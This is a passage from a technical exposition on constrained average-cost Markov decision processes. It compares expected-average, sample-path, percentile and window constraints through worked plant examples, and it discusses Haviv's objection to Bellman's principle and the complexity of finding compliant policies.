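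It can do so in cycles. In cycle k, it runs clean for 9k hours, spends an hour switching, runs dirty for k hours, and spends an hour switching back.

| Cycle just finished (k) | Hours so far | Length of latest dirty spell, hours | Running average cost | Running average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 0.2500 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 570 | 10 | 0.1316 | 1.061 |
| 100 | 50,700 | 100 | 0.1036 | 1.096 |
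| 1,000 | 5,007,000 | 1,000 | 0.1004 | 1.100 |

After K cycles, the plant has spent 2K of roughly 5K² hours on changeovers, so that share tends to zero. The average cost tends to 0.1 and the average reward to 1.1.

Every policy that reaches 1.1 and complies on every run must still run dirty for one hour in ten on average, but its share of changeovers must fall to zero. The number of dirty spells therefore grows more slowly than the number of dirty hours, so the average length of the spells increases without bound. The plant that ran dirty from hour k³ showed that the constraint permits ever longer violations, and here the controller needs them to reach the optimum.

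Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues (2010) use an example of this kind in *Generalized Mean-payoff and Energy Games* to prove that a controller with finite memory can fail where one with unlimited memory succeeds. Their system has two states. Staying in one earns 2 units of one resource per step, staying in the other earns 2 units of another resource, and moving between them earns nothing. The controller must average at least 1 unit of each resource per step. It can do so by alternating between the states, staying n steps in each, and increasing n without limit. A deterministic controller with finite memory eventually repeats a fixed cycle. To keep earning both resources, it must include moves in that cycle, so they take up a fixed share of its steps and its two averages add up to less than 2.

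The same controller can achieve an average of 2 in both resources at once if the average reward is measured by its lim sup, the optimistic reading. It uses stays whose lengths grow rapidly, like the blocks that let the original plant satisfy a constraint on the lim inf of average cost.

Other work uses the same arithmetic. *Energy mean-payoff games* (2019) gives a construction in which the controller goes round each of two loops Z times in round Z. After Z rounds, the total loss from the links between the loops is of order Z and the number of steps is of order Z², so the average loss per step tends to zero. Brázdil and colleagues give a more general method for limits that apply to single runs. The controller follows a series of stationary policies, each closer to the target than the last, and follows each one for longer.

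A controller with a fixed schedule can come very close to the optimal reward of 1.1 an hour. If the changeover plant repeats a cycle of m dirty hours, 9m + 18 clean hours and two changeovers, it meets the limit exactly and earns 1.1 − 0.4/(m + 2) an hour. Dirty spells must last 398 hours, or about 17 days, for the reward to come within 0.001 of the optimum. If the designer forbids dirty spells longer than 24 hours, the best possible reward is about 1.085 an hour, a loss of only 1.4 per cent.

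The plant does not need to count the hours either. *Perfect-Information Stochastic Games with Generalized Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2016) explains that in this setting a randomized stationary policy can reproduce the long-run frequencies of any finite-memory policy. Each hour, the plant could leave dirty mode with probability 1/(m + 1) or clean mode with probability 1/(9m + 19), and its averages would match those of the fixed cycle.

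Ross and Varadarajan (1989) prove in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* that near-optimal stationary policies exist in every communicating MDP where some policy meets the cost limit with probability one. If the limit applies to expected costs instead, such policies may not exist.

### What ergodicity assumptions secure and what they leave out

Many theorems about constrained MDPs exclude problems in which an early action cannot be undone. Brázdil and colleagues note that research on constraints has mostly focused on restricted classes such as unichain MDPs, which have stationary optimal policies and simpler linear programs. Learning theory often assumes ergodicity, which means that every policy keeps visiting every state.

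Chen, Jain and Luo (2022) note in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints* that this makes the long-run averages of a stationary policy independent of the starting state. It also makes the mixing time finite, so under any such policy the probability of being in each state gets close to its long-run value within a bounded number of steps. The hitting time, defined as the inverse of the smallest long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state, is finite too. A learner can therefore recover from any mistake.

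In an ergodic model, every policy keeps visiting every state, so a rupture can't be permanent and no policy can avoid it forever. A modeller has to either leave the rupture out, or give the tank a small chance of recovering and even the most careful operator a small chance of rupturing it.

These small chances can delay the guarantee. Chen and colleagues assume for their ergodic algorithm that the number of steps is at least 30 times the product of the number of actions and the larger of the mixing and hitting times. If the most careful policy leaves the tank ruptured for one hour in a billion, the hitting time is at least a billion. With two actions, the theorem applies only after at least 60 billion hours, or nearly seven million years.

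Ergodicity also excludes transient states, such as the pump's "new" state, where a rough installation cost 1,000. A violation bound proved for ergodic MDPs therefore doesn't cover the installation.

Weak communication is a milder assumption. It allows transient states and lets a badly chosen policy get stuck in part of the system, but it excludes an avoidable permanent rupture. Chen and colleagues describe weak communication as necessary for learning, even without constraints. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* gives an example without weak communication in which every policy fails because the system visits the critical state only once. An operator who doesn't know which of two valves will rupture the tank has the same problem, because testing the wrong one destroys the tank. This explains why theorists assume weak communication, but it doesn't show that a particular plant satisfies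 the assumption.

Even weak communication does not guarantee that an optimal stationary policy exists. Chen and colleagues, citing a textbook by Puterman, state that the constrained problem always has one, with averages that don't depend on the starting state. Aggarwal and colleagues repeat the claim. Yu and colleagues contradict it with a two-state example in their paper on weakly communicating CMDPs. The plant with changeovers is another counterexample, because its stationary policies get arbitrarily close to 1.1 but never reach it. In their later paper on state augmentation, Yu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and assume that an optimal stationary policy exists.

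Instead of making this assumption, one could compare a learner with a nearly optimal stationary policy, but the violation bound can then be much larger. In the changeover plant, the cost bias of such a policy has a span of 0.9(m + 1), where m + 1 is the mean number of hours between entering dirty mode and leaving it. The span is about 359 for a policy within 0.001 of the optimum and about 3,600 for one within 0.0001. The violation bound for the state-augmentation algorithm contains the square of this span, so a benchmark ten times closer to the optimum makes that term about a hundred times larger.

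## Average over all runs or on every run

In the burner example, the operator converts with probability 0.9 and otherwise keeps the old burner, so the expected average cost is exactly the limit of 0.1. If the operator converts, the hourly cost is 0 from then on and the long-run average is 0. If not, the cost is 1 every hour and so is the average. The policy therefore complies if the limit applies to the mean over all possible runs, but not if it applies to each run separately.

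### Three ways to apply one limit

Write A_T for the running average cost after T steps. Costs depend on chance, and sometimes on the controller's own coin tosses, so A_T differs from run to run. With E for the expected value over all runs and P for probability, a designer can impose any of these constraints:

- Expected-average constraint: lim sup E[A_T] ≤ d
- Sample-path constraint: P(lim sup A_T ≤ d) = 1
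- Percentile constraint: P(lim sup A_T ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ, where δ is the largest acceptable probability that a run fails

The sample-path constraint is the percentile constraint with δ = 0. For the tank with an hourly charge of 1 after a rupture and a limit of 0.1, the expected-average constraint allows a rupture probability of up to 0.1, the percentile constraint allows up to δ, and the sample-path constraint requires that probability to be zero.

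The expected-average constraint averages over runs before taking the limit. Brázdil and colleagues take each run's lim sup first and then average over runs, which can give a different value. Suppose a fair coin toss at the start decides the original plant's schedule. On heads, the plant follows the schedule of dirty and clean blocks that keep doubling in length. On tails, it follows the same schedule with dirty and clean swapped. The expected cost of every hour is 1/2, so E[A_T] is always 1/2. But on either schedule the running average keeps returning to nearly 2/3, so the mean of the lim sups is 2/3.

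The order matters less for what a controller can achieve. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, reports that with finitely many states and costs bounded below, the lowest achievable average cost is the same in either order and for both the lim inf and the lim sup. With infinitely many states, these values can differ. The result concerns minimizing one cost without constraints, so it doesn't mean that the same policies satisfy both versions of a cost limit.

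### A limit on every run also limits the mean

When costs are bounded, every policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected-average constraint. The proof uses Fatou's lemma, which states that for random quantities X_T that are never negative,

E[lim inf X_T] ≤ lim inf E[X_T]

Suppose every cost lies between 0 and C, and let X_T = C − A_T. Subtracting from C turns a lim sup into a lim inf, so the lemma gives

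C − E[lim sup A_T] ≤ C − lim sup E[A_T]

and therefore

lim sup E[A_T] ≤ E[lim sup A_T]

Under the sample-path constraint, lim sup A_T is at most d with probability one, so the right side is at most d, and therefore the left side is too.

The proof needs the upper bound C. Suppose that in hour k a machine has an accident with probability 1/k², independently of other hours, and that the accident costs k². The probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one only finitely many accidents happen and the run's average cost tends to 0. But the expected cost of every hour is 1, so the expected average is also 1. If the limit is 0.1, the machine satisfies the sample-path constraint, but its expected average cost is ten times the limit. A finite MDP can't behave like this, because its costs have a maximum.

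The converse is false even for the one-state plant. Compare a controller that tosses a weighted coin every hour with one that tosses it once and then runs dirty forever or clean forever:

| | Toss every hour | Toss once |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of each hour | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Expected reward of each hour | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Share of runs that meet the limit | 100% | 90% |
| Highest long-run average on any run | 0.1 | 1 |
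| Standard deviation of the running average after a million hours | 0.0003 | 0.3 |

The expected-average constraint doesn't distinguish between these controllers, although one plant in ten violates the limit forever under the single toss. Derman's linear program doesn't either, because its variables are the expected shares of dirty and clean hours.

A limit d on the expected average gives some protection against severe runs. Costs are never negative here, so if each run's average settles to a value, at most a fraction d/m of the runs can average m or more. With d = 0.1, no more than a fifth of the runs can average 0.5 or more. But almost every run can still average slightly over the limit. If 99.9 per cent of plants average 0.1001 and the rest average zero, the expected average is just under 0.1.

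A percentile constraint has the opposite weakness, since it limits how many runs fail but not how badly they fail. If the plant must comply with probability 0.95, the controller earns the most by running dirty forever on 5 per cent of runs, chosen at random, and one hour in ten on the rest. Further violations on a run already chosen to fail don't affect whether the constraint is met. The expected reward is 1.145, but the expected cost is 0.145.

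### When the two constraints agree

Under a stationary policy with one recurrent class, almost every run has the same long-run average cost, which equals the expected average. In a unichain MDP, every stationary policy has one recurrent class, and some stationary policy is optimal under the expected-average constraint. That policy therefore meets the sample-path constraint too. Every policy that meets the sample-path constraint also meets the expected-average constraint, so this stationary policy is optimal under both.

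Ross and Varadarajan note in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* that the two criteria are equivalent for certain classes of MDP but have different feasible and optimal policies in many nontrivial problems. In the plant with changeovers, for example, the best average reward is 1.1 under either constraint, but the single toss that achieves it under the expected constraint violates the sample-path constraint.

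The best rewards under the two constraints can differ when a run may end up in a part of the system that it can't leave. With the burner, the expected-average constraint allows a reward of 1.1 an hour, but the sample-path constraint requires the operator to convert on every run, which earns only 1. The optimal policy is then to convert in the first hour, which is a stationary rule with no coin toss.

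Ross and Varadarajan (1991) proved a general result of this kind in *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint*. In any finite MDP where some policy meets the sample-path constraint, for any ε > 0, some stationary policy comes within ε of the best expected reward. Their proof splits the states into transient states and maximal recurrent classes, which are much like the regions in the linear program of Brázdil and colleagues.

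The split lets us treat each region separately. Inside a region, the controller can travel freely, so we can find the highest average reward achievable with an average cost of at most d. If no policy in the region meets that limit, no run may stay there. The controller then has to steer the run into one of the remaining regions with probability one, choosing those with the highest rewards. The steering itself has no cost constraint because it takes only finitely many steps. For the burner, "old" is a region with a cost of 1, which is above the limit, so no run may stay there, and "new" is a region with a reward of 1.

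Under the expected-average constraint, by contrast, the value of a region depends on what happens in the others. An old burner is acceptable if enough runs convert. This is why a stationary policy can fall short by a fixed amount, and why the starting state matters. *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes* (2019) proves that, under its conditions, an optimal stationary policy exists again if the designer can also choose the probabilities of the starting states. If one new plant in ten starts with an old burner, nine start with a clean one and no operator ever converts, the expected cost is 0.1 and the expected reward is 1.1. The randomness is now in the choice of plant instead of the policy, and one plant in ten still violates the limit forever.

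### Haviv's objection

Dynamic programming relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, that an optimal policy is also optimal from every state it may reach later. A planner can therefore solve for later states first and work backwards. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that this principle can fail under the expected-average constraint.

An invented system starts with a fair coin toss that the controller can't influence. Heads sends it to class A, where every hour has cost 0 and reward 1. Tails sends it to class B, the original plant with its dirty and clean modes. The system can't move between the classes, and the limit on the expected average cost is 0.1.

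If the controller runs B dirty for a share q of the hours, the expected average is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × q. The best plan sets q = 0.2, which brings the expected average to the limit of 0.1. If the system had started in B, the highest allowed q would be 0.1. So a controller that follows the best plan and finds itself in B runs the plant at twice the limit, and the only justification is that the system might have gone to A.

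Haviv's own example goes in the other direction, and Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reproduce its numbers. The limit is on the expected frequency of visits to bad states, which may be at most 0.125. From the start, the system goes with probability 0.5 to a chain that visits bad states 20 per cent of the time and earns nothing. Otherwise it goes to a state where the controller can choose between two other chains:

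| Choice | Frequency of bad states | Reward per step | Expected frequency from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.05 | $10 | 0.125 |
| b | 0.10 | $20 | 0.150 |

Both choices are within the limit when considered alone, and b gives twice the reward. But the controller has to choose a, because runs that went to the bad chain have used up most of the allowance. Nothing the controller does now will affect those runs.

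Haviv concludes that the form of the constraint causes the problem, and that sample-path constraints avoid it. In a sample-path version of the invented example, B has a limit of 0.1 whether the run started in B or reached it by chance.

This remedy can be too strict. In Haviv's example, half the runs enter the chain with a frequency of 0.2 whatever the controller does, so no policy satisfies a sample-path limit of 0.125 from the start. Chong and colleagues conclude that constraints should cover only what the decision maker controls. A percentile constraint with δ = 0.5 would allow the unavoidable failures and let the controller choose b, but it breaks Bellman's principle too. From the start, the runs that enter the bad chain account for all the permitted failures, so the controller must meet the limit with probability 1 once it has a choice. If the system started at that choice, half of its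 runs could fail.

### A limit that changes along the way

Chong and colleagues defend a modified form of the principle. They argue that the optimal policy stays optimal at later states, but for a problem with a different limit. Suppose a plan reaches state y with probability p, and that runs which go elsewhere have an average cost of w. The limit that remains at y is

(d − (1 − p)w) / p

In Haviv's example this is (0.125 − 0.5 × 0.2)/0.5 = 0.05, and only choice a meets it. In the invented example it is (0.1 − 0)/0.5 = 0.2, which equals the rate at which the plan runs B.

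An exchange argument shows why the plan must be optimal under this remaining limit. If another way of continuing from y earned more and kept the average cost within that limit, the controller could switch to it whenever it reached y. The whole plan would then earn more and still satisfy d, so the original plan would not have been optimal.

Chong and colleagues prove their version with a Lagrange multiplier, a fixed penalty per unit of cost. Their conditions require the long-run average of reward minus penalties to be the same in every chain the run can enter. Haviv's example doesn't meet this requirement for any penalty of zero or more, since the bad chain yields no reward and has more penalized visits, which makes its average lower than the others'. Chong and colleagues' arithmetic for the example is still right, because the exchange argument doesn't need the condition.

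Chong and colleagues call the worry about a moving limit legitimate and connect it with time consistency, a requirement from the theory of risk-averse planning that decisions should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. They also point out that the limit can become unreasonably loose in states the system rarely reaches. If the coin in the invented example sent the system to B with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, the remaining limit there would be 1. The controller could then run dirty forever in B, and its cost there would matter less as B became rarer.

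### Fleets and single systems

A company that operates a thousand such plants has a good reply to Haviv. About half of its plants will be in class B, and those in class A run without cost. If all the plants discharge into the same river, the total matters more than each plant's share, and running the B plants at 0.2 meets the company's limit. The company planned for about 500 plants to be in B, so it isn't surprised when a particular plant turns out to be one of them.

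Brázdil and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend the expected average for judging many instances of a system together, and probabilities over runs for someone interested in a single run. Their example is a file server that gives a user a connection of 2,000 kB/s with probability 0.2 and 20 kB/s with probability 0.8. The expected speed is 416 kB/s, which is a reasonable measure for the administrator, but no user receives it. A user who wants at least 1,500 kB/s cares only about the 20 per cent chance of a fast connection. If the administrator raised the slow speed to 120 kB/s, the expected speed would rise to 496 kB/s, but that user's chance would still be 20 per cent.

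Pooling costs across a fleet works only if the plants' outcomes are largely independent. With 1,000 independent plants, the standard deviation of the fleet's average cost is about 0.003. The average will still exceed 0.1 in nearly half of all cases, but usually by very little, and running the B plants at 0.19 instead of 0.2 reduces the chance of exceeding 0.1 to about 5 per cent. If a single event, such as a fuel shortage, puts all the plants in the same class, the fleet's average cost is either 0 or 0.2, as it would be for one plant.

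It must also make sense to add up the harm across plants. This works for the total load on a shared river, but not for smoke that affects only a plant's neighbours, because people who live next to a B plant get no benefit from clean air near an A plant.

A single plant has only one run, so no other runs can offset its violations. If the limit is meant to guarantee how this plant will behave, the expected average is therefore the wrong measure. The plant's designer could still defend a limit on the expected average as a way to assess risk before the outcome is known, as an insurer would.

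### Memory and randomization

The versions of the constraint also require different controllers. Under expected averages, a controller needs to remember at most one switch, but Brázdil and colleagues show that it may also need to randomize. Without randomizing, the burner's controller either converts at a fixed hour or never converts, however much it remembers. Its average cost is 0 or 1, so it can't use the allowance of 0.1.

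If the limits apply to single runs, exact optimality can require unlimited memory, as in the changeover plant, where the stays in each mode grow ever longer. Brázdil and colleagues show that if some policy brings several long-run averages to their targets on the same run with probability ν, then for any margin ε > 0 a randomized stationary policy, which needs no memory, brings them within ε of those targets with at least the same probability. Deterministic stationary policies can't always do this. In the changeover plant, they can only stay in one mode or switch every hour, so their long-run average cost is 0 or 1.

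This result covers targets that must all hold on the same run, but not a controller that maximizes expected reward under a percentile limit on cost. The original plant, which had to comply with probability 0.95, earned 1.145 by running dirty forever on 5 per cent of runs. Its controller has to remember in every hour which kind of run it is on. Because the plant has only one state, a stationary policy gives all runs the same average and earns at most 1.1.

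Brázdil and colleagues can check in polynomial time whether a controller can meet given targets, either as expected averages or with a given probability. A designer who works with probabilities should expect sudden jumps, however. In Haviv's example, the highest achievable probability of keeping a run's frequency of bad states within a limit depends on the limit as follows:

| Limit on the frequency of bad states | Highest achievable probability of compliance |
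|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 0 |
| From 0.05 up to, but not including, 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 or more | 1 |

Each region either can or can't meet a given limit, so the highest achievable probability of compliance is the highest probability of reaching a region that can. A finite MDP has finitely many regions, so this probability takes only finitely many values as the limit changes. Raising the limit from 0.06 to 0.19 doesn't change the probability, but raising it from 0.19 to 0.2 doubles it.

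### Combining the two versions

A designer can combine the two versions. Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský (2015), in *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study controllers that optimize expected averages while also guaranteeing averages on single runs. In one example, an investor maximizes the expected long-run profit per step, subject to a 95 per cent probability that the long-run average isn't a loss. In another, a vendor maximizes expected profit but, with probability one, sends each customer catalogues no more often than a set frequency. The vendor could relax this to 95 per cent and let the best 5 per cent of customers receive catalogues very often.

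Their linear program makes the difference between the constraints easy to see. With x(s,a) again standing for the long-run shares, the expected-average constraint is a single inequality over the whole system:

Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d

For the sample-path constraint, the program has a separate inequality for each region:

Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d × Σ x(s,a), with both sums over the region's own states and actions

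In the invented example with classes A and B, each class has a total share of 0.5. The single inequality, 0.5q ≤ 0.1, allows q up to 0.2. The inequality for B, 0.5q ≤ 0.1 × 0.5, allows q only up to 0.1, because A's unused allowance no longer counts toward B's limit.

Chatterjee and colleagues show that the controller can reproduce any balanced set of shares inside a region on almost every run, so one inequality per region is enough. If the shares consist of separate loops, the controller moves between the loops more and more rarely, as in the changeover plant.

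For a percentile constraint, the program splits each share into a part for runs that must meet the limit and a part for runs that need not. The regional inequality applies only to the first part, whose total must be at least 1 − δ. In the plant that had to comply with probability 0.95, the runs that must meet the limit have a total share of 0.95, and dirty hours in those runs can make up 0.095 of all hours. The other 0.05 can all be dirty, which gives the expected cost of 0.145.

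The designer can stop the controller from exploiting these uncommitted runs by also limiting the expected average cost to 0.1. Since the plant's reward is always one more than its cost, its best expected reward then falls back to 1.1. The designer could instead cap the expected average at 0.1 and every run's average at 0.2. This still permits the plan that runs B at 0.2, but rules out the single toss that leaves one plant in ten dirty forever.

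A designer who sets several percentile limits must also say whether the required probability applies to each limit separately or to meeting all of them in the same run. If a plant must meet a pollution limit with probability 0.8 and a noise limit with probability 0.8, different runs may fail each limit, so as few as 60 per cent of runs may meet both. Chatterjee and colleagues give algorithms for both cases. These take polynomial time in the size of the MDP, but when each limit has its own probability, the time grows exponentially with the number of limits.

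### Early violations on every run

None of these versions restricts early costs, because the sample-path constraint is prefix-independent too. By the earlier proof, changing the costs of the first N steps on every run leaves each run's lim sup unchanged. The same runs therefore meet the limit, and the probability of compliance doesn't change, so the percentile constraint is prefix-independent as well.

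The pump with the rough installation therefore satisfies a sample-path limit of 0.2, and the plant that runs dirty for its first 1,000 hours satisfies a limit of 0.1. The combined linear program leaves out the costs of steps outside the regions, as the program for expected averages does.

Yu also defines a stricter average, which uses the worst starting time for each length of period and then lets the length grow. A constraint on this average would rule out the plant whose dirty spells get longer forever, because some period of every length is entirely dirty. It would also rule out the changeover plant's ever longer stays. But it would still allow the 1,000 dirty opening hours, because their share of a period shrinks toward zero as the period gets longer.

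Under a sample-path constraint, then, low-cost runs can't offset violations on other runs, but later hours can still dilute early violations on the same run. The expected amount of early violation can even be infinite. Suppose the plant draws a random whole number N at the start, with probability 1/√n that N is at least n, and runs dirty for N hours before cutting back to one hour in ten. One plant in a thousand then runs dirty for at least its first 114 years. N is finite on every run, so every run meets the limit, but the expected excess cost is about 1,800 after a million hours and about 18,000 after a hundred million, and grows without bound.

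## Constraints that also bind early

To limit early costs, a designer needs a constraint that the plant can violate within a finite number of steps. The options range from a limit on the cost of each step to a cap on the total excess. They differ in what they let the plant do, how much its controller has to remember, and how hard it is to compute a good policy.

### A limit on every step

The strictest option requires c_t ≤ d at every step t. A dirty hour costs 1 and the plant's limit is 0.1, so the plant may never run dirty and its average reward falls from 1.1 to 1. The reward falls because the plant has only two modes. If it could blend them within an hour, it could run at a cost of exactly 0.1 every hour and still average a reward of 1.1.

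A limit on the expected cost of each step would still allow the plant to make one random choice that, with probability 1/10, leaves it running dirty forever. The limits below therefore apply to the costs of each run, unless noted otherwise.

### A limit on every window

A window constraint limits the average over every stretch of w consecutive steps:

(c_k + c_{k+1} + … + c_{k+w−1}) / w ≤ d for every k ≥ 1

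Control theorists call this a transient average constraint. Mueller, Angeli and Allgoewer (2014), in *Transient average constraints in economic model predictive control*, introduced it as a stricter form of the long-run average constraint. They had in mind a chemical reactor whose inflow or heat flux over a fixed period must not exceed a limit. Rosenfelder, Köhler and Allgöwer (2019), in *Stability and performance in transient average constrained economic MPC without terminal constraints*, add the examples of electric motors that overheat and power grids whose frequency drifts. Heat builds up in a motor over a known time, so running it gently next year won't keep it from overheating now.

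With w = 1 the constraint is the per-step limit. With w = 100 and d = 0.1, any 100 consecutive hours may contain at most 10 dirty ones, so a dirty spell can last at most 10 hours, and at least 90 clean hours must follow a spell that long. The first window starts at the first hour, so the rule applies equally to the start of the run.

A limit of 876 dirty hours per calendar year allows 1,752 in a row, half at the end of December and half at the start of January. Applying the same limit to a sliding window of 8,760 hours allows only 876.

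The right window length depends on how long the surroundings can absorb an imbalance. In *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes*, Gaba and Guha (2025) describe a power plant that has to supply 10 megawatts on average. Supplying 240 megawatts for one hour and nothing for the other 23 meets that requirement, but it is useless if nobody can store the energy, so they suggest requiring 10 megawatts every hour. A grid with a day's worth of storage could use a 24-hour window.

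A window constraint also implies the long-run average constraint. Any T steps split into complete windows, which average at most d, and a remainder shorter than w. For the plant with w = 100, the remainder adds the most excess when it consists of 10 dirty hours, so the total cost never exceeds 0.1T by more than 9.

### Why the controller has to remember past costs

Whether the plant may run dirty in the current hour depends on what it did in the previous w − 1 hours. Rosenfelder and colleagues therefore add the last w − 1 costs to the state. Their controller uses model predictive control, so it makes a new plan at every step. Each plan must satisfy the limit on every window that ends within the plan, including those that began in the past.

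Leaving out past costs would defeat the constraint. Suppose the plant's controller plans 10 hours ahead and requires only that the plan average at most 0.1. It may plan one dirty hour followed by nine clean ones, carry out the dirty hour, and then plan again. If it puts the dirty hour first every time, every plan complies but the plant always runs dirty. Mueller, Angeli and colleagues (2014), in *Convergence in economic model predictive control with average constraints*, show that enforcing a long-run average also requires adding a constraint to the planning problem that changes over time. The rule of Angeli and colleagues that adds the costs so far to those of the plan serves this purpose.

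The extra memory can greatly increase the number of states. With w = 100, the plant's last 99 hours can contain at most 10 dirty ones, which still allows about 17 trillion possible records. A method that computes an action for every state in advance can't list them all. Model predictive control stores only the 99 costs that occurred and plans from those.

Long windows also make the theory harder. Many such controllers force each plan to end at or near the best steady state, which helps to prove that the system settles there. Engineers often leave this requirement out because it is complicated to design and limits where the system can operate. Rosenfelder and colleagues prove that even without it, a long enough optimal plan spends w consecutive steps close to the best steady state. It has to stay that long for the stored costs to settle too. Their bound applies only to plans of more than w²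 steps, which is over 10,000 hours for a 100-hour window, although shorter plans may work in practice.

### What a window costs in lost reward

The window does not reduce the original plant's long-run earnings. If the plant runs dirty every tenth hour, it has exactly 10 dirty hours in every 100 and still earns 1.1 an hour.

The plant with changeovers does lose reward under a window. Each changeover takes an hour and has a cost of 1, so even without a window the plant approaches 1.1 an hour only by making its dirty spells longer and longer. A window of 100 hours allows a cost of 10, enough for two changeovers and a dirty spell of 8 hours. Repeating this with 90 clean hours in between earns 1.06 an hour, the most any schedule can earn. With a 1,000-hour window, the best reward is 1.096 an hour. In general, a window of w hours lowers the reward by 4/w an hour from 1.1 if 0.1w is a whole number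 greater than 4.

Randomizing causes more trouble. If the original plant independently runs dirty with probability 0.1 each hour, about 42 per cent of 100-hour windows contain more than 10 dirty hours. Lowering the probability doesn't solve this, because any fixed positive probability eventually produces 11 dirty hours in a row. The controller has to keep a record of its dirty hours and adjust to it.

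Sometimes no controller can keep every window within the limit. The pump has a long-run average cost of 1/6 and a limit of 0.2, but it spends more than 20 hours under repair in roughly a quarter of all 100-hour windows. A longer window makes breaches rarer but can't rule them out, because a repair can last any number of hours. A designer who wants a window constraint for the pump has to either accept some probability of a breach or limit the expected cost of each window.

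### Windows in verification

Chatterjee and colleagues define their windows differently in their 2013 paper. They work with payoffs that must average at least some threshold, but the definition carries over to costs. A window opens at every step k and closes at the first step at which the average cost since k is at most d. Their direct fixed window condition requires every window to close within w steps. That is, for every k there must be some length l ≤ w with

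(c_k + … + c_{k+l−1}) / l ≤ d

The control version requires the average over exactly w steps to be within the limit, while this version requires it only over some window of at most w steps. A clean hour meets the limit by itself, as a window of one step. A spell of n dirty hours needs 9n clean hours after it, so with w = 100 the longest spell is again 10 hours.

This condition is looser than the control version, however. It allows the plant to run dirty for 9 hours, clean for 81, dirty for 10 and clean for 90, because the window from the first hour closes at hour 90 and the one from hour 91 closes at hour 190. But the first 100 hours contain 19 dirty ones, which violates the control version.

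In return, a run that meets the condition still meets it when the designer increases w. If every window closes within 100 hours, every window also closes within 150. Chatterjee and colleagues chose the definition partly for this reason. The control version lacks this property. A plant that repeats 10 dirty hours and 90 clean ones complies with w = 100. With w = 150 the limit is 15 dirty hours, and the plant fails because its first 150 hours contain 20.

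The looser condition also needs far less memory. When a window closes, every window that opened inside it has already closed or closes at the same time, because otherwise the outer window would have closed earlier. The controller therefore only needs to track the oldest open window. Brihaye, Delgrange and colleagues (2019), in *Life is Random, Time is Not*, use this to turn window conditions in MDPs into ordinary problems of avoiding bad states, by adding the open window's length and running total to the state. For the plant with w = 100, that makes about 1,100 combinations instead of 17 trillion.

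### Direct windows and windows that start later

Not every window condition binds early. Chatterjee and colleagues define two versions of theirs:

- Direct: every window from the first step onward closes within w steps.
- Prefix-independent: there is some step after which every window closes within w steps.

The plant with 1,000 dirty opening hours fails the direct version but passes the prefix-independent one, because after hour 1,000 it runs dirty only every tenth hour. The prefix-independent version limits later spells but exempts any finite opening. A designer who adds a window constraint to stop early violations has to use the direct version.

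Gaba gives an example in which the exemption changes what a controller can do. The controller must ensure that, on every run, the average payoff over two-step windows is eventually at least 1. It can stay in a safe state that meets this threshold or try to reach a state where the windows average 5. Each failed attempt returns it to the safe state and leaves a window below the threshold. If the controller stops trying after N failures, the guarantee still holds on every run because the failures all fall within a finite prefix. A large enough N makes the probability of reaching the better state as close to 1 as desired. Under the direct version, a single failure would break the guarantee.

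Chatterjee and colleagues also consider bounded windows, where the designer doesn't set the length but some finite length must work for the whole run. Gaba and Guha give an example of a stream this excludes, with −1 once and +1 once, then −1 twice and +1 twice, and so on. Its long-run average is 0, but its stretches of −1 grow without limit, so no finite length works. The plant's growing spells, with k dirty hours starting at hour k³, fail for the same reason.

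A plant can fail the direct version of the bounded condition even though the designer sets no maximum window length. If it runs dirty for its first 1,000 hours and then for one hour in every ten, its running average stays above 0.1 forever, so the window that starts at the first hour never closes.

Chatterjee and colleagues bound how long a window has to be in a system where an opponent chooses some of the moves. If a controller can keep the average strictly on the right side of the threshold whatever the opponent does, it can also close every window, from the first step on, within (|S| − 1)(|S|W + 1) steps, where |S| is the number of states, the weights are whole numbers and W is the largest of them in absolute value. For a system with 10 states and the plant's costs, we can give a clean hour the weight +1 and a dirty hour −9, which makes the bound 819 hours. A possible one-off cost of 1,000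 raises W to 9,999 and the bound to about 900,000 hours, or a century, so the guarantee then does little to restrict the early years.

This guarantee does not extend to systems that depend on chance. Brihaye and colleagues describe a process that loses one unit, waits until a coin comes up heads, gains one unit and starts again. Its long-run average is zero, so it meets a threshold of zero. But however long the designer makes the windows, the wait for heads exceeds that length infinitely often with probability one.

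### How hard it is to find a policy

Chatterjee and colleagues study whether a controller can satisfy a window condition against an opponent, and Brihaye and colleagues study whether it can do so with a given probability in an MDP. Their results for a single cost are:

| Window condition | Against an opponent | In an MDP, with a given probability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, fixed length | Polynomial time | PSPACE-hard |
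| Prefix-independent, fixed length | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Prefix-independent, bounded length | No polynomial method known | No polynomial method known |

Where the running time is polynomial, it is polynomial in both the window length and the size of the system. Theorists don't expect any polynomial-time method to exist for a PSPACE-hard problem.

In an MDP, the condition that binds early is the harder one to solve. Under a prefix-independent condition, the controller only has to reach a region where it can reliably close windows, and the costs on the way there don't matter. Under a direct condition, it has to weigh every cost on the way against the probability of success, which is hard even in systems that never return to the same state. However, the algorithm of Brihaye and colleagues is slow mainly when the costs are very large numbers, and the problem is again solvable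 in polynomial time if the required probability is 1.

Requiring probability 1 is restrictive, though. Any breach of a direct fixed window happens within finitely many steps, so if a breach is possible, it has positive probability. As Gaba notes, satisfying the condition with probability 1 is therefore the same as satisfying it on every possible run. The controller has to plan as if an opponent chose every random outcome.

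A controller needs at most w memory states for a single prefix-independent window of length w. Gaba shows that it can need more to guarantee both that every run eventually meets a lower threshold and that almost every run meets a higher one. Finding a policy still takes only polynomial time, but the controller may need as many memory states as the system has states, even for short windows. The upper bound is on the order of the number of system states times w.

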